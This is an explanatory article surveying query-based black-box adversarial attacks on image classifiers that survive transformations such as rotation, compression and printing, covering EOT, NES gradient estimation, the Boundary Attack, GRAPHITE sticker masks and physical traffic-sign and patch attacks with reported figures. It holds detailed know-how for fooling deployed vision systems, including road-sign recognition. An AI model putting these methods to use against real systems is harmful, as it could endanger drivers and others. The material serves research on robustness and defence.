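# Query-based black-box adversarial attacks that survive input transformations, and how their success rates are reported

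## What is a query-based black-box attack, and what can happen to the image before the model sees it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A query-based black-box attack searches for such an alteration without knowing the network's inner workings. The attacker sends an image to the classifier, reads the answer, changes the image a little and sends it again. Each image sent, together with the answer returned, is one query. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one image.

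Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on networks that classify exactly the pixels the attacker submits. Outside the laboratory, the image may first pass through a camera, resizing, compression or a defence that adds noise, and an alteration that fooled the network in testing may then stop working. How hard it is to make an attack survive these changes depends on the attacker's goal and on what the attacker can observe.

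### Goals and perturbation budgets

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must return a specific class that the attacker chose beforehand. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that published evaluations count errors against the original image's true label, which assumes that the alteration has not changed what the image shows. This assumption is safe for faint noise but less safe for large edits.

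Without a limit on the alteration the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in another photograph. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε. If x is the original image and δ is the change, the attacker must keep ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Three norms are common:

- L0 is the number of pixel values that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
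- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose an image has only four grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and compare two ways of altering it.

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.03, 0.03, −0.03, 0.03) | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031, a common choice) may make the change in the lower row but not the one above it. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.05 may make the upper change but not the lower one. The norms also scale differently with the number of values changed. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and moving every one of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12, although each value moves by only about 3% of the brightness range. Some attackers have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change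 that works.

### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would move the scores. A black-box attacker cannot compute this gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead builds the adversarial example on a different network, the surrogate, and relies on the target making the same mistake. A query attack works on the target directly, and some hybrid attacks also use a surrogate so that they need fewer queries.

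A transfer attack needs no queries, but its success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared query and transfer attacks on eleven classifiers, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Their query attack, which alters the picture inside an image generator, cut average accuracy to 12.1% with 720 queries per image. The strongest transfer attack cut it to 17.7%, which is a modest gap given that the transfer attack made no queries.

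Query-based attacks differ in how much of the model's output the attacker sees. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence scores for the classes. In a hard-label attack, also called decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Many commercial services fall in between and return scores for the few most likely classes. Scores generally make attacks stronger, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), but attackers need a method that can use them. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based attack to a service that returns only the top class and its score, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. An existing hard-label attack, which ignored the score, outperformed the adapted attack at most query counts.

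### Searching with scores

A score-based attacker first needs a single number to push down, the loss. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, use a common one. For an untargeted attack on an image of class y,

f(x) = M_y(x) − max M_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y,

where M_j(x) is the model's score for class j. If "cat" scores 0.70 and the runner-up "dog" scores 0.20, the loss is 0.50, and the attack has succeeded once the loss is below zero. For a targeted attack on class h, the loss is the best score among the other classes minus the score of h.

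Gradient estimation is one of the two basic ways to lower this number. The attacker draws a random direction u, with one normally distributed number per pixel value, moves the image a small distance μ along it, and computes

g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u.

The fraction is approximately the slope of the loss along u, and multiplying it by u gives a direction. For example, if an image has two pixels, with u = (0.5, −1.2) and μ = 0.01, and the loss falls from 0.300 to 0.292, then the slope is −0.8 and g is (−0.40, 0.96). The attacker steps against g, so the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker.

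Because the entries of u are independent with variance one, the average of g over many draws approaches the true gradient as μ shrinks. A single draw is nearly useless for a real image, because a random direction among 150,528 values is almost at right angles to the gradient (the typical cosine is about 0.003). The attack therefore uses most of its queries to average over many draws. The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack measures the loss on both sides of x, so it needs 2q queries for q directions. ZOsignSGD, a related method, compares the loss at q points with one shared value at x, so it needs q + 1. Both methods then move every value up or down by the same small step, according to the sign of the estimate, and bring the result back within the perturbation budget.

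Random search does not use the gradient. The attacker proposes a change μu, queries x + μu, and keeps the change only if f(x + μu) − f(x) < 0. The methods differ mainly in the changes they propose. SimBA takes its proposals from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions and tries each one forwards and backwards. Square Attack proposes a square patch at a random position, with every colour channel in it pushed to the edge of the L-infinity budget. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible change, while gradient-free search tends to do better under a fixed budget, especially in L-infinity. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence, still divides score-based attacks into these two groups.

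Both methods depend on a small difference between two answers. If the loss really falls from 0.500 to 0.498, but something disturbs each answer by 0.01, the attacker can no longer tell a good step from a bad one.

### Searching with labels alone

With hard labels, the difference is nearly always zero. A slightly altered image of a cat is still labeled "cat", so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface in image space that separates one class from another. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first effective hard-label attack on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack, which moves along this surface.

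The attacker starts with an image that the model already gives a label that is wrong for the original picture. This is random pixels in an untargeted attack and a photograph of the target class in a targeted one. The attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant, then queries the model. If the answer is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and queries again. The attacker discards any step that brings back the right answer, and adjusts the step lengths along the way. Near a flat stretch of the decision boundary, about half of the sideways steps should still give the wrong answer, so if far fewer do, the attacker shortens them. In one targeted run that started from a picture of a Dalmatian, the classifier still answered "Dalmatian" after about 10,000 queries, when a person would have seen only a tiger cat.

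The results were about as good as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, both of which use gradients. Running the walk until it converged took an average of about 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images, though far fewer were enough to make the change imperceptible.

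Hard-label attackers now work with far fewer queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests targeted attacks with budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries. The attacker picks a direction that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, finds how far the image must move in that direction before the model labels it as the target class, and then reverses the change for blocks of pixel values to reduce that distance. Much of the difficulty is finding a direction that reaches the target class at all. On ImageNet, directions pointing towards a random picture from some other class reached the target class 0.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for directions pointing towards a picture of the target class.

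Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai services, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. A few of the changes to the images were as small as those in the laboratory, but most had a squared size of 10⁻³ to 10⁻², at least ten thousand times larger. They did not determine why, but any processing that a commercial service applies to an image before classifying it also affects the answers the attacker gets.

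### Three situations that share a name

Papers use "input transformation" for at least three situations, and surviving means something different in each.

Sometimes an adversarial image must still work after it is printed and photographed from an unknown angle in unknown light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) extended this to three dimensions with a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern was adversarial. Of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", the target class, 16 as some other wrong class and 2 correctly as a turtle. The attacker knows only roughly what range of transformations to expect, so survival is measured as the share of sampled transformations under which the image still gets the result the attacker wants. This share is the image's transform-robustness, which Athalye and colleagues call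 "adversariality". They had white-box access and optimised the average result over random transformations, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

A deployed system may instead apply one fixed transformation, called a preprocessor, t, to every input, so the attacker's queries return M(t(x)) rather than M(x). *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) gives the example of a system that crops a 256 × 256 pixel image to its central 224 × 224. The crop removes 23% of the pixels, and an attacker who does not know about it wastes effort altering them. Because the transformation never varies, one query with the finished file shows whether the attack survives it. The search for that file is harder, though, and Sitawarin and colleagues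 found attacks up to seven times less effective, measured by perturbation size, with a single preprocessor in front of the classifier.

An attacker who cannot tell which preprocessor is in use may have to allow for different possibilities, as with variation in real-world conditions. Face-recognition systems, for instance, use different software to detect and crop the face. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that transfer attacks that simulated this step while building the image worked better against systems with other detectors, but slightly worse where the attacker's detector already matched the target's.

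The remaining situation is a defender who changes every query at random. In the random input noise defence that Qin and colleagues study, the system adds fresh noise νv to each image before classifying it, with v drawn anew every time and ν setting its strength. The difference on which a score-based attacker relies then becomes

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂),

and part of it reflects the defender's two draws, v₁ and v₂, and has nothing to do with the attacker's step. Survival now makes two demands. The search has to make progress although the same file can get different answers on different occasions, and the finished image has to fool the classifier again on a draw of noise that played no part in the search. A single wrong answer from the system is weak evidence of the latter.

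In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet as ways to remove adversarial perturbations. These included JPEG compression, which is a fixed preprocessor, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs and can pick at random among similar patches. Their best defences eliminated 60% of attacks in a gray-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the defence. They eliminated 90% in a setting they called black-box, in which the attacker made adversarial images on one network and transferred them to another that had been trained on transformed images. Neither figure covers query-based attacks.

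The gray-box result did not hold once attackers knew about the defence. A few months later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used that knowledge and white-box access to attack the same five transformations. They reached 100% targeted success and reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest one. The 60% is best read as a measure of how much not knowing the defence hindered an attacker in 2017.

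### When the transformation is the attack

In all of these cases a perturbation has to survive a transformation, but in some attacks a natural-looking transformation is itself the perturbation. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over plain-language instructions for editing a photograph. A language model proposes a new background, a change of weather and a change of material or colour, and an image editor makes each edit. The attacker queries the classifier with the edited images and uses the scores to find the edit that came closest to causing an error. The language model then refines that edit, while a second routine combines edits and keeps only the combinations that improve the score.

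With at most 100 queries per image, the method succeeded on between 77.9% and 97.7% of images, depending on which of eight classifiers it attacked. Successful attacks took 6 to 14 queries on average. These results look much better than those for attacks on pixel values, but the method has no norm bound, and replacing the whole background is a far larger change than 8/255 per value. The results also depend more on the assumption that the true label stays the same. Song and colleagues use the same language model that proposes the edits to check that the main object is intact and the scene is plausible. Whether the edited picture would still fool the classifier after printing or compression is a separate question, because the new weather or background is the attack itself, not a transformation that the attack has to survive.

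*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests whether deployed image-moderation services remain stable under simple, ready-made image transformations. It does not search for these transformations or optimise them against the target.

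## How can an attack with access to scores be made to work across many transformations?

An adversarial image made for one exact view tends to fail when the view changes. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tests this with JPEG compression, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail. Only about 15% of the images made with Square Attack had a confidence loss below 0.05 after compression, and the median loss was 0.50. An attacker who expects such changes can include them in the search.

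### Averaging the loss

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the loss at a single image with its average over many altered copies. The attacker first chooses a distribution T, a rule for drawing transformations at random, such as "rotate by any angle between −30° and 30°, all equally likely". The attacker then looks for the image x′ that minimises

F(x′) = E[f(t(x′))], with t drawn from T,

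while keeping ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here f is the attack's loss, t(x′) is the transformed image, and E stands for the average over draws of t. Nobody can try every angle, so in practice the attacker averages over a random sample.

Athalye and colleagues, who introduced EOT, drew new transformations at every step, computed the network's gradient through each one and averaged the results. In their largest test, on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, T combined rotation by up to 22.5° either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, a slight change in brightness, added noise and a shift in position. They then tested each adversarial image under 1,000 new draws from T. On average, the network assigned the target class on 96.4% of draws and the correct class on 0.9%. It classified the original images correctly on 70.0% of draws.

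The choice of loss matters because a high average can hide failures in individual views. Suppose there are only two views, and one candidate image gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in the first and 0.30 in the second, while another gives it 0.60 in both. The first candidate has the higher average probability (0.645 against 0.60), but it may well fail in the second view. Athalye and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the probability, which penalises a bad view more heavily. The second candidate scores higher on that measure (−0.51 against −0.61).

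### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attacker cannot compute the gradient of F but can estimate it. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) does this with natural evolution strategies (NES).

Leave the transformations out for a moment. The attacker queries x + μu for normally distributed directions u. Over many draws the queried images form a cloud around x, with average loss

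S(x) = E[f(x + μu)].

Moving x shifts the cloud. The loss at any given point stays the same, so S changes only because some points become likelier and others less likely. For a normal distribution, the likelihood of the point x + μu changes at a relative rate of u/μ as x moves. Weighting each loss by this rate gives the gradient:

∇S(x) = (1/μ) E[f(x + μu) · u].

The right-hand side contains only the loss, which the attacker calculates from the returned scores, and the direction, which the attacker drew. To add transformations, the attacker also draws a random t for each query and sends t(x + μu). The same argument then gives

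∇E[f(t(x + μu))] = (1/μ) E[f(t(x + μu)) · u],

with both averages taken over u and t together. This is the gradient of the EOT loss, slightly smoothed by the random changes. Each query contributes one term to the average, and the attacker needs no access to the network's internals.

The attacker doesn't need the derivative of t either. This is useful for JPEG compression, whose rounding steps have no informative gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a white-box method of altering photographs to prevent their use in deepfakes, relies on a differentiable approximation of JPEG for its optimisation. A score-based attacker can run the ordinary compressor and query the model with the compressed image.

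NES compares losses in pairs, at x + μu and x − μu, and works better when both queries in a pair use the same transformation t. Suppose μ is 0.01 and, with the image rotated by 12°, the losses are 0.612 at x + μu and 0.606 at x − μu. The estimated slope along u is 0.006/0.02 = 0.3. If the second query had instead used a rotation of 25°, with a loss of 0.750, the estimate would be −6.9, which has the wrong sign and is 23 times as large. Averaging out such errors takes many more queries.

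An attacker can use the same transformation t for both queries in a pair only if they control the random draws. When the defender adds the noise, the attacker can only repeat queries and average the scores, which Qin and colleagues also call EOT. An attacker who sees only labels can instead count how many transformations give the desired result, as the hard-label attack GRAPHITE does.

### Where the extra queries go

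The estimate now has two sources of error. The attacker has tried only some of the possible directions, and has seen each of them under only some of the possible transformations. Suppose that, in some unit, slope estimates have a variance of 1 between directions, and that the choice of transformation adds a variance of 4 for any given direction. With n directions and m independent transformations for each, the variance of the average is

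1/n + 4/(nm).

The table applies this to a run of 100 steps, with one query for each combination of direction and transformation. An attack that also queries the opposite of each direction needs twice as many.

| Directions per step | Transformations per direction | Queries in 100 steps | Variance of each step's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.024 |
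| 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.005 |

Trying 20 transformations for each of 50 directions takes 20 times as many queries and cuts the variance to about a quarter. The same 100,000 queries give a much lower variance when each one uses a new direction and a new transformation, because they then reduce both the error from sampling directions and the error from sampling transformations. The numbers 1 and 4 are invented, but whatever their values, using one transformation per direction gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of queries.

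A white-box attacker gets an exact gradient for each random draw, so averaging more draws is the obvious use of extra effort. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a randomised defence, compares white-box attacks that average 5, 10 or 20 draws at each gradient step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered the defended model's accuracy by a further 5.8 percentage points at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, and by about 19 points at 8/255. These results may not carry over to a score-based attacker, which also has to find out which directions matter.

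Testing each candidate under several transformations is easier to justify in random search, because the attacker has to accept or reject each change immediately. With only one random rotation, a useless change may look good because that rotation happened to be easy. The attacker can instead compare the old and new images on the same set of, say, 20 rotations, which takes 20 queries per candidate if the old image's losses are already recorded. If the set never changes, however, the search may find an image that works on those 20 rotations and few others. Drawing a new set each time avoids this, but the attacker then has to query the old image again too, which doubles the number of queries.

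Checking the result also takes queries. Testing on 100 random transformations after each of 100 steps would take 10,000 queries, twice as many as the search with the fewest queries in the table.

### The first black-box result

The 2017 preprint does report transformation-tolerant examples, which Ilyas and colleagues describe as the first made with black-box access. They randomly chose 10 images from the ImageNet validation set and a random target class for each. The classifier was InceptionV3, a standard network of the time, and T was a rotation by any angle between −30° and 30°. Each attack ran until more than 90% of a random sample of 100 rotations gave the target class. The preprint also tests the same kind of attack without transformations:

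| | No transformation | Rotation up to 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 10 |
| L-infinity budget | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Original top-1 accuracy | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Attack success rate | 99.2% | 95.7% (mean) |
| Mean queries | 24,780 | 3,780,000 |

The 99.2% success rate is a share of images, while the 95.7% rate is the average share of random rotations that gave the target class.

The attack on rotated images used about 150 times as many queries, but this is only a rough guide to how many more queries robustness requires. Its perturbation budget was twice as large, which should have made the task easier, so the ratio at an equal budget could be higher. However, only ten images were tested, so one or two difficult ones could dominate the mean. The attacks without transformations were also limited to one million queries per image, well below the average for the rotated images. Ilyas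 and colleagues do not report how many rotations they used per direction, so some of the 3.78 million queries may have been used for repeated averaging that adds little.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the preprint, covers attackers who have few queries, see only part of the output or see only labels.

### Choosing the transformations

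EOT gives no guarantee outside T. An image optimised for rotations of up to 30° may fail at 40°, or at 10° if somebody also compresses the file. *MetaCloak-JPEG* reports, for example, that perturbations optimised over blurring, cropping and flipping resisted filtering but not JPEG compression. It proposes including JPEG in most of the draws, because the major social-media platforms compress uploads. The frequency matters because a transformation that appears in 1% of draws has little effect on the average.

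A wider T generally requires a larger perturbation, so making T as broad as possible isn't the answer either. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel value with a random one, which no perturbation can survive because nothing of the attacker's image is left.

For a physical object, T can only approximate what the camera will see. When Athalye and colleagues made their 3D-printed turtle, they allowed for halved or doubled brightness, camera noise and printing errors in each colour channel. They made a baseball in the same way, with "espresso" as the target label. The classifier labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and recognised it correctly in 10. It gave the turtle its target label in 82 of 100.

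A poor choice of T can also make the test too easy. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) studied adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker sticks on an object. The usual simulation rotates, scales and warps the patch as a flat picture and pastes it into a photograph. Yuan and Zhang instead reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions and rendered the patch from new viewpoints. They compared both methods with photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Success rates from the reconstructions showed 99.3% agreement with those from the photographs, against 93.5% for the flat method. The flat method could be badly wrong at close range and steep angles, predicting high success where the real patch almost never worked. Patches optimised with an EOT that modelled the geometry worked from a wider range of views.

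### Score-based attacks since 2025

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic-sign recognition with far fewer queries than the 2017 experiment. They printed a pattern of small squares on transparent film and shone an infrared lamp through it onto the sign. The pattern is invisible to people but shows up on a camera without an infrared filter. They found the pattern by random search over the positions of the squares.

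For the physical tests they minimised the expected loss over a T based on how a car sees a sign. It included:

- changes of perspective of up to 35° on two axes
- rotation by up to 6°
- lightness changes of up to 20%
- misalignment of the pattern by up to 5 pixels
- motion blur and sign sizes down to 18 × 18 pixels

The query budget was 2,500 per pattern. If the attacker tries 20 transformations per candidate and counts each as a query, the budget covers only 125 candidates. The attack could still succeed because the search was much smaller than in the 2017 experiment. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, squares 14 pixels wide have only 256 possible positions, while Ilyas and colleagues had to adjust every pixel value. The change from the infrared light also had no small L-infinity limit.

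Zimmer and colleagues made ten patterns for each type of attack. Indoors, all of them worked in the three targeted scenarios and the untargeted one. In a car park, nine of ten made a speed limit look like a lower one, eight of ten made one look like a higher one, and all ten made a stop sign look like a speed limit. In drive-by tests at 10 or 30 km/h, the intended error occurred in 80% to 99% of video frames, depending on the scenario and speed. These tests mostly stayed within T, with viewing angles of 10° to 27° in the stationary ones. One drop in success occurred at positions where the lamp's reflections on the sign became more prominent, an effect missing from the list of transformations.

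*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack on object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. PatchBandit learns where to place a patch, updates its pixels with NES, and enlarges it when progress stalls. One version adds to the objective a confidence term averaged over transformations, as in EOT. The attack counts as a success if the detector's confidence in its original top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less, on the patched image with no transformation applied.

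| Detector | Success and median queries without EOT | Success and median queries with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5%, 1,079 | 79.3%, 1,582 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7%, 177 | 87.6%, 249 |
| YOLOS | 59.1%, 290 | 60.2%, 288 |

EOT raised the median number of queries by 40% to 50% on the first two detectors and made almost no difference on YOLOS. These increases are small compared with the 150-fold increase of 2017, but an attack counts as successful here even if the patch fails under every transformation. The success rates therefore don't measure how much robustness the extra queries added. The query counts are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives a median of 49 for the YOLOv5 attack without EOT, with the same success rate and patch size.

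MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed one patch, attached it to a bottle and photographed it under four conditions. From the front and at a slight tilt, the detector's top labels were "chair" and "TV monitor". On two other bottles the top label was still "bottle", with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81. They counted these two results as errors because the detector drew the box in the wrong place or had low confidence, but neither result would have passed the test they used for digital images.

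## How can it be done when the model returns only a label?

A small change to an image rarely alters its label, so a single answer gives a hard-label attacker no gradient to follow. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes what the attacker observes as a step function that jumps at the decision boundary and is flat on both sides.

Hard-label attackers often measure a distance instead, as Yuan and colleagues do in GuidedRay. For a direction θ and a target class y, a binary search can find

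g(θ) = the smallest μ > 0 for which F(x + μθ/‖θ‖) = y,

where F gives the model's label for an image. A small turn of θ usually changes this distance only a little, so the attacker can estimate which turns shorten it. OPT-attack, a method from 2019, works this way and runs a new binary search for each direction it tries.

An attacker who expects transformations has a problem because g describes only a single view of the image. The search ends just across the decision boundary, so a slight rotation or blur can push the image back over it.

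### Counting labels over many views

*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) replaces the distance with transform-robustness, estimated by querying the model with n randomly transformed copies of the candidate image and counting how many get the target label. Athalye and colleagues had used this measure to evaluate finished images, but GRAPHITE's search tries to increase it.

Suppose 62 of 100 copies get the target label, and 66 do after a small change to the image. The attacker can use this 0.04 increase in the fraction, whereas a single query would probably have shown no difference. The count changes gradually because the copies lie at different distances from the decision boundary, so a small change moves only the nearest ones across it.

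Feng and colleagues wanted an attack that someone could print as stickers and put on a real object. Earlier sticker attacks on traffic signs needed white-box access and a person to choose where the stickers went, as *Robust physical perturbation attacks and defenses for deep learning visual classifiers* recounts. GRAPHITE chooses the area automatically. A mask M marks the pixels that the attacker may change, δ holds the changes, and the ideal attack minimises

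λ‖M‖₀ − E[F(t(x + M·δ)) = y]

over both M and δ. Here ‖M‖₀ is the number of pixels in the mask. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the transformed image gets the target label and 0 otherwise, so its average over random transformations t is the transform-robustness. The weight λ sets how much transform-robustness the attacker will give up for a smaller mask. Nothing in the objective limits how far a pixel inside the mask may change.

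Feng and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of transform-robustness to find out whether it is smooth enough to optimise. This constant is the change in transform-robustness divided by the size of the change in the perturbation. The largest value they saw, using 1,000 transformations and three attacks on a stop sign, was 0.056. A step of length one, as used in the attack, therefore changed transform-robustness by at most 5.6 percentage points.

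This rules out sudden jumps, at least near those three images, but it doesn't guarantee a usable slope. The attack used 100 transformations, not 1,000. At a transform-robustness of 78%, an estimate from 100 random copies has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If two estimates use separate draws, their difference has a standard error of about 6 points, which is as large as the biggest change in the test. Reusing the same 100 transformations for both estimates should remove much of the noise.

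A low Lipschitz constant can also be bad for the attacker, since a completely flat function has a constant of zero and querying it reveals nothing. Transform-robustness is flat where all the copies get the target label by a wide margin and where none comes close to getting it.

### Three simpler attacks

Feng and colleagues first tried three simpler attacks on all 90 ordered pairs of ten classes from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. Each attack starts from a picture of the target sign, then alternates between improving the perturbation and removing pixels from the mask, beginning with the least important according to the estimated gradient. The attacks differ in how they improve the perturbation.

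| Attack | Successful pairs | Transform-robustness | Mean queries | Share of image in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary search alone | 90 | 1.5% | 920,000 | 24% |
| Boundary search with EOT | 81 | 80.0% | 1,959,000 | 59% |
| Direct optimisation of transform-robustness | 81 | 97.9% | 5,500 | 97% |

The averages cover only the successful pairs. For the plain boundary search, which uses OPT-attack, a success is any untransformed image that gets the target label. The attack always succeeded by this measure, but it searches for a point as close to the decision boundary as possible, and very few transformed copies of that point kept the target label. The repeated binary searches account for the large number of queries.

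Adding EOT changes the boundary search's test so that an image passes only if at least 80% of its transformed copies get the target label. The search still stops just past the threshold, so the average transform-robustness is 80.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

Each test uses 100 queries but returns only "pass" or "fail", so it loses the gradual changes in the count. As a result, 1.96 million queries allow fewer than 20,000 tests, while the plain search could make about 920,000. This may be why the attack never moved away from its starting direction, the picture of the target sign, which remained clearly visible in the results.

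Direct optimisation used only 5,500 queries because the search stopped early. When the target sign covers nearly the whole image, almost every transformed copy gets the target label, and small changes to the perturbation make no difference, so the estimated gradient falls to zero. The attacker then can't rank the pixels, and the mask stops shrinking while it still covers 97% of the image. The high transform-robustness is unsurprising, since the attacker has largely replaced one sign with another.

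### Choosing the area, then the colours

GRAPHITE gets out of the flat region by shrinking the mask without a gradient, and only then adjusts the colours. Feng and colleagues prove that a general version of the mask problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient way to solve every large case. They therefore use a greedy procedure.

The attacker pastes the target sign over the original one, so that the mask covers the whole object, and then cuts pieces out of this overlay:

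1. **Ranking.** The attacker cuts out one patch of 4 × 4 pixels, measures the transform-robustness of what is left, puts the patch back and moves on to the next. Patches that matter least go to the top of the list.
2. **Coarse reduction.** A binary search finds how many patches from the top of the list the attacker can remove together while keeping transform-robustness at 85% or more. If the overlay never reaches 85%, all the patches stay.
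3. **Fine reduction.** The attacker goes through the remaining patches one by one and removes each one for good if this improves the joint objective and leaves transform-robustness at 65% or more.
4. **Boosting.** With the mask fixed, the attacker changes the colours inside it to raise transform-robustness.

The details of the first three steps are mainly there to keep the count informative. Removing a single pixel would rarely change the count, while very large patches would restrict the shape of the mask. Starting from the original sign and adding small pieces of the target wouldn't work, because nearly every piece would give a transform-robustness of about 0%. The 65% floor stops the attacker from removing so much that boosting starts where small changes rarely affect the count. Feng and colleagues found they needed this floor in practice.

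Boosting uses random gradient-free optimisation, which estimates a gradient the same way score-based attacks do, but with transform-robustness in place of the loss. In each step, the attacker tries ten random directions within the mask, moving a distance of one in each, and averages the estimates. The published formula subtracts this average, which would lower transform-robustness. The stated aim is to raise it, so the attacker has to add the average instead.

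Each measurement of transform-robustness takes n queries, and Feng and colleagues set n to 100.

| Stage | Queries |
|---|---|
| Ranking | n × number of patches |
| Coarse reduction | n × logarithm of the number of patches |
| Fine reduction | n × number of patches left after coarse reduction |
| Boosting | n × 11 per step, up to a budget of 20,000 |

Each boosting step takes 11 measurements, one for each of the ten directions and one at the starting point. A step uses 1,100 queries in total, so the budget allows only about 18 steps.

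Boosting may not need such careful measurements. As with scores, the attacker should get a more accurate gradient estimate by trying 1,000 directions once each than by trying ten directions 100 times each. Careful measurements are more useful in fine reduction, which accepts or rejects each change immediately, as random search does. Feng and colleagues tried values of n from 10 to 100 and found that larger values generally gave smaller masks and higher transform-robustness. But they changed n in both parts of the attack together, so we can't tell from this test where the extra queries helped.

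### Results on 1,806 pairs of signs

The main test covered every combination of an original class and a different target class among the 43 in GTSRB, or 1,806 pairs. The classifier was a small network that had 97.7% accuracy on the ordinary test images. Feng and colleagues took their own photograph of a stop sign and downloaded pictures of the other signs, so the attacker didn't need any training images. The random transformations combined:

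- a change of viewing angle of up to 50° to either side
- small errors in cropping
- strong lightening or darkening
- blurring of the perturbation

On average, the attacks reached a transform-robustness of 77.8% with a mask covering 16.6% of the image and used 126,000 queries. The results varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of 17.5 percentage points for transform-robustness and 12 for mask coverage.

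On the 90 pairs from the earlier tests, which allow a more direct comparison, the two-stage attack reached 75.3% with a mask of 16.8% and 129,500 queries, although it worked on larger pictures than the three simpler attacks. It needed about a fifteenth as many queries as the boundary search with EOT and covered less than a third of the area. A white-box version of GRAPHITE reached 77.5% on the same pairs with a mask of 8.8% and about 40,500 passes through the network, so having only labels roughly doubled the area and tripled the number of model evaluations.

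About half of the remaining queries were avoidable. Feng and colleagues repeated the main test with the patches in random order, which eliminates the ranking and the coarse reduction. The average number of queries fell from 126,000 to 62,100, while transform-robustness fell only from 77.8% to 76.4% and the mask grew from 16.6% to 17.2% of the image. If n is also reduced to a single transformation, the attack needs only 572 queries, but average transform-robustness drops to 19.9%.

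A second round of mask reduction and boosting comes closer to the original joint objective, but it was hardly worthwhile. On the 90 pairs, it cut the mask by 19% but used 65% more queries and lowered transform-robustness by about a point.

The attack did worst when the original sign was a triangle. Feng and colleagues say they found attacks on all 1,806 pairs, but their detailed results for 90 of the pairs include three with a transform-robustness of 0%, all on triangular signs. One of those was turning a "yield" sign into a stop sign. Turning the yield sign into an 80 km/h limit reached only 7%, and into a pedestrian sign only 4%. A round or octagonal target doesn't fit inside a triangle, so the overlay starts with a low transform-robustness, too low for the attacker to cut any of it away. In these three yield attacks, the mask still covered 43% of the picture.

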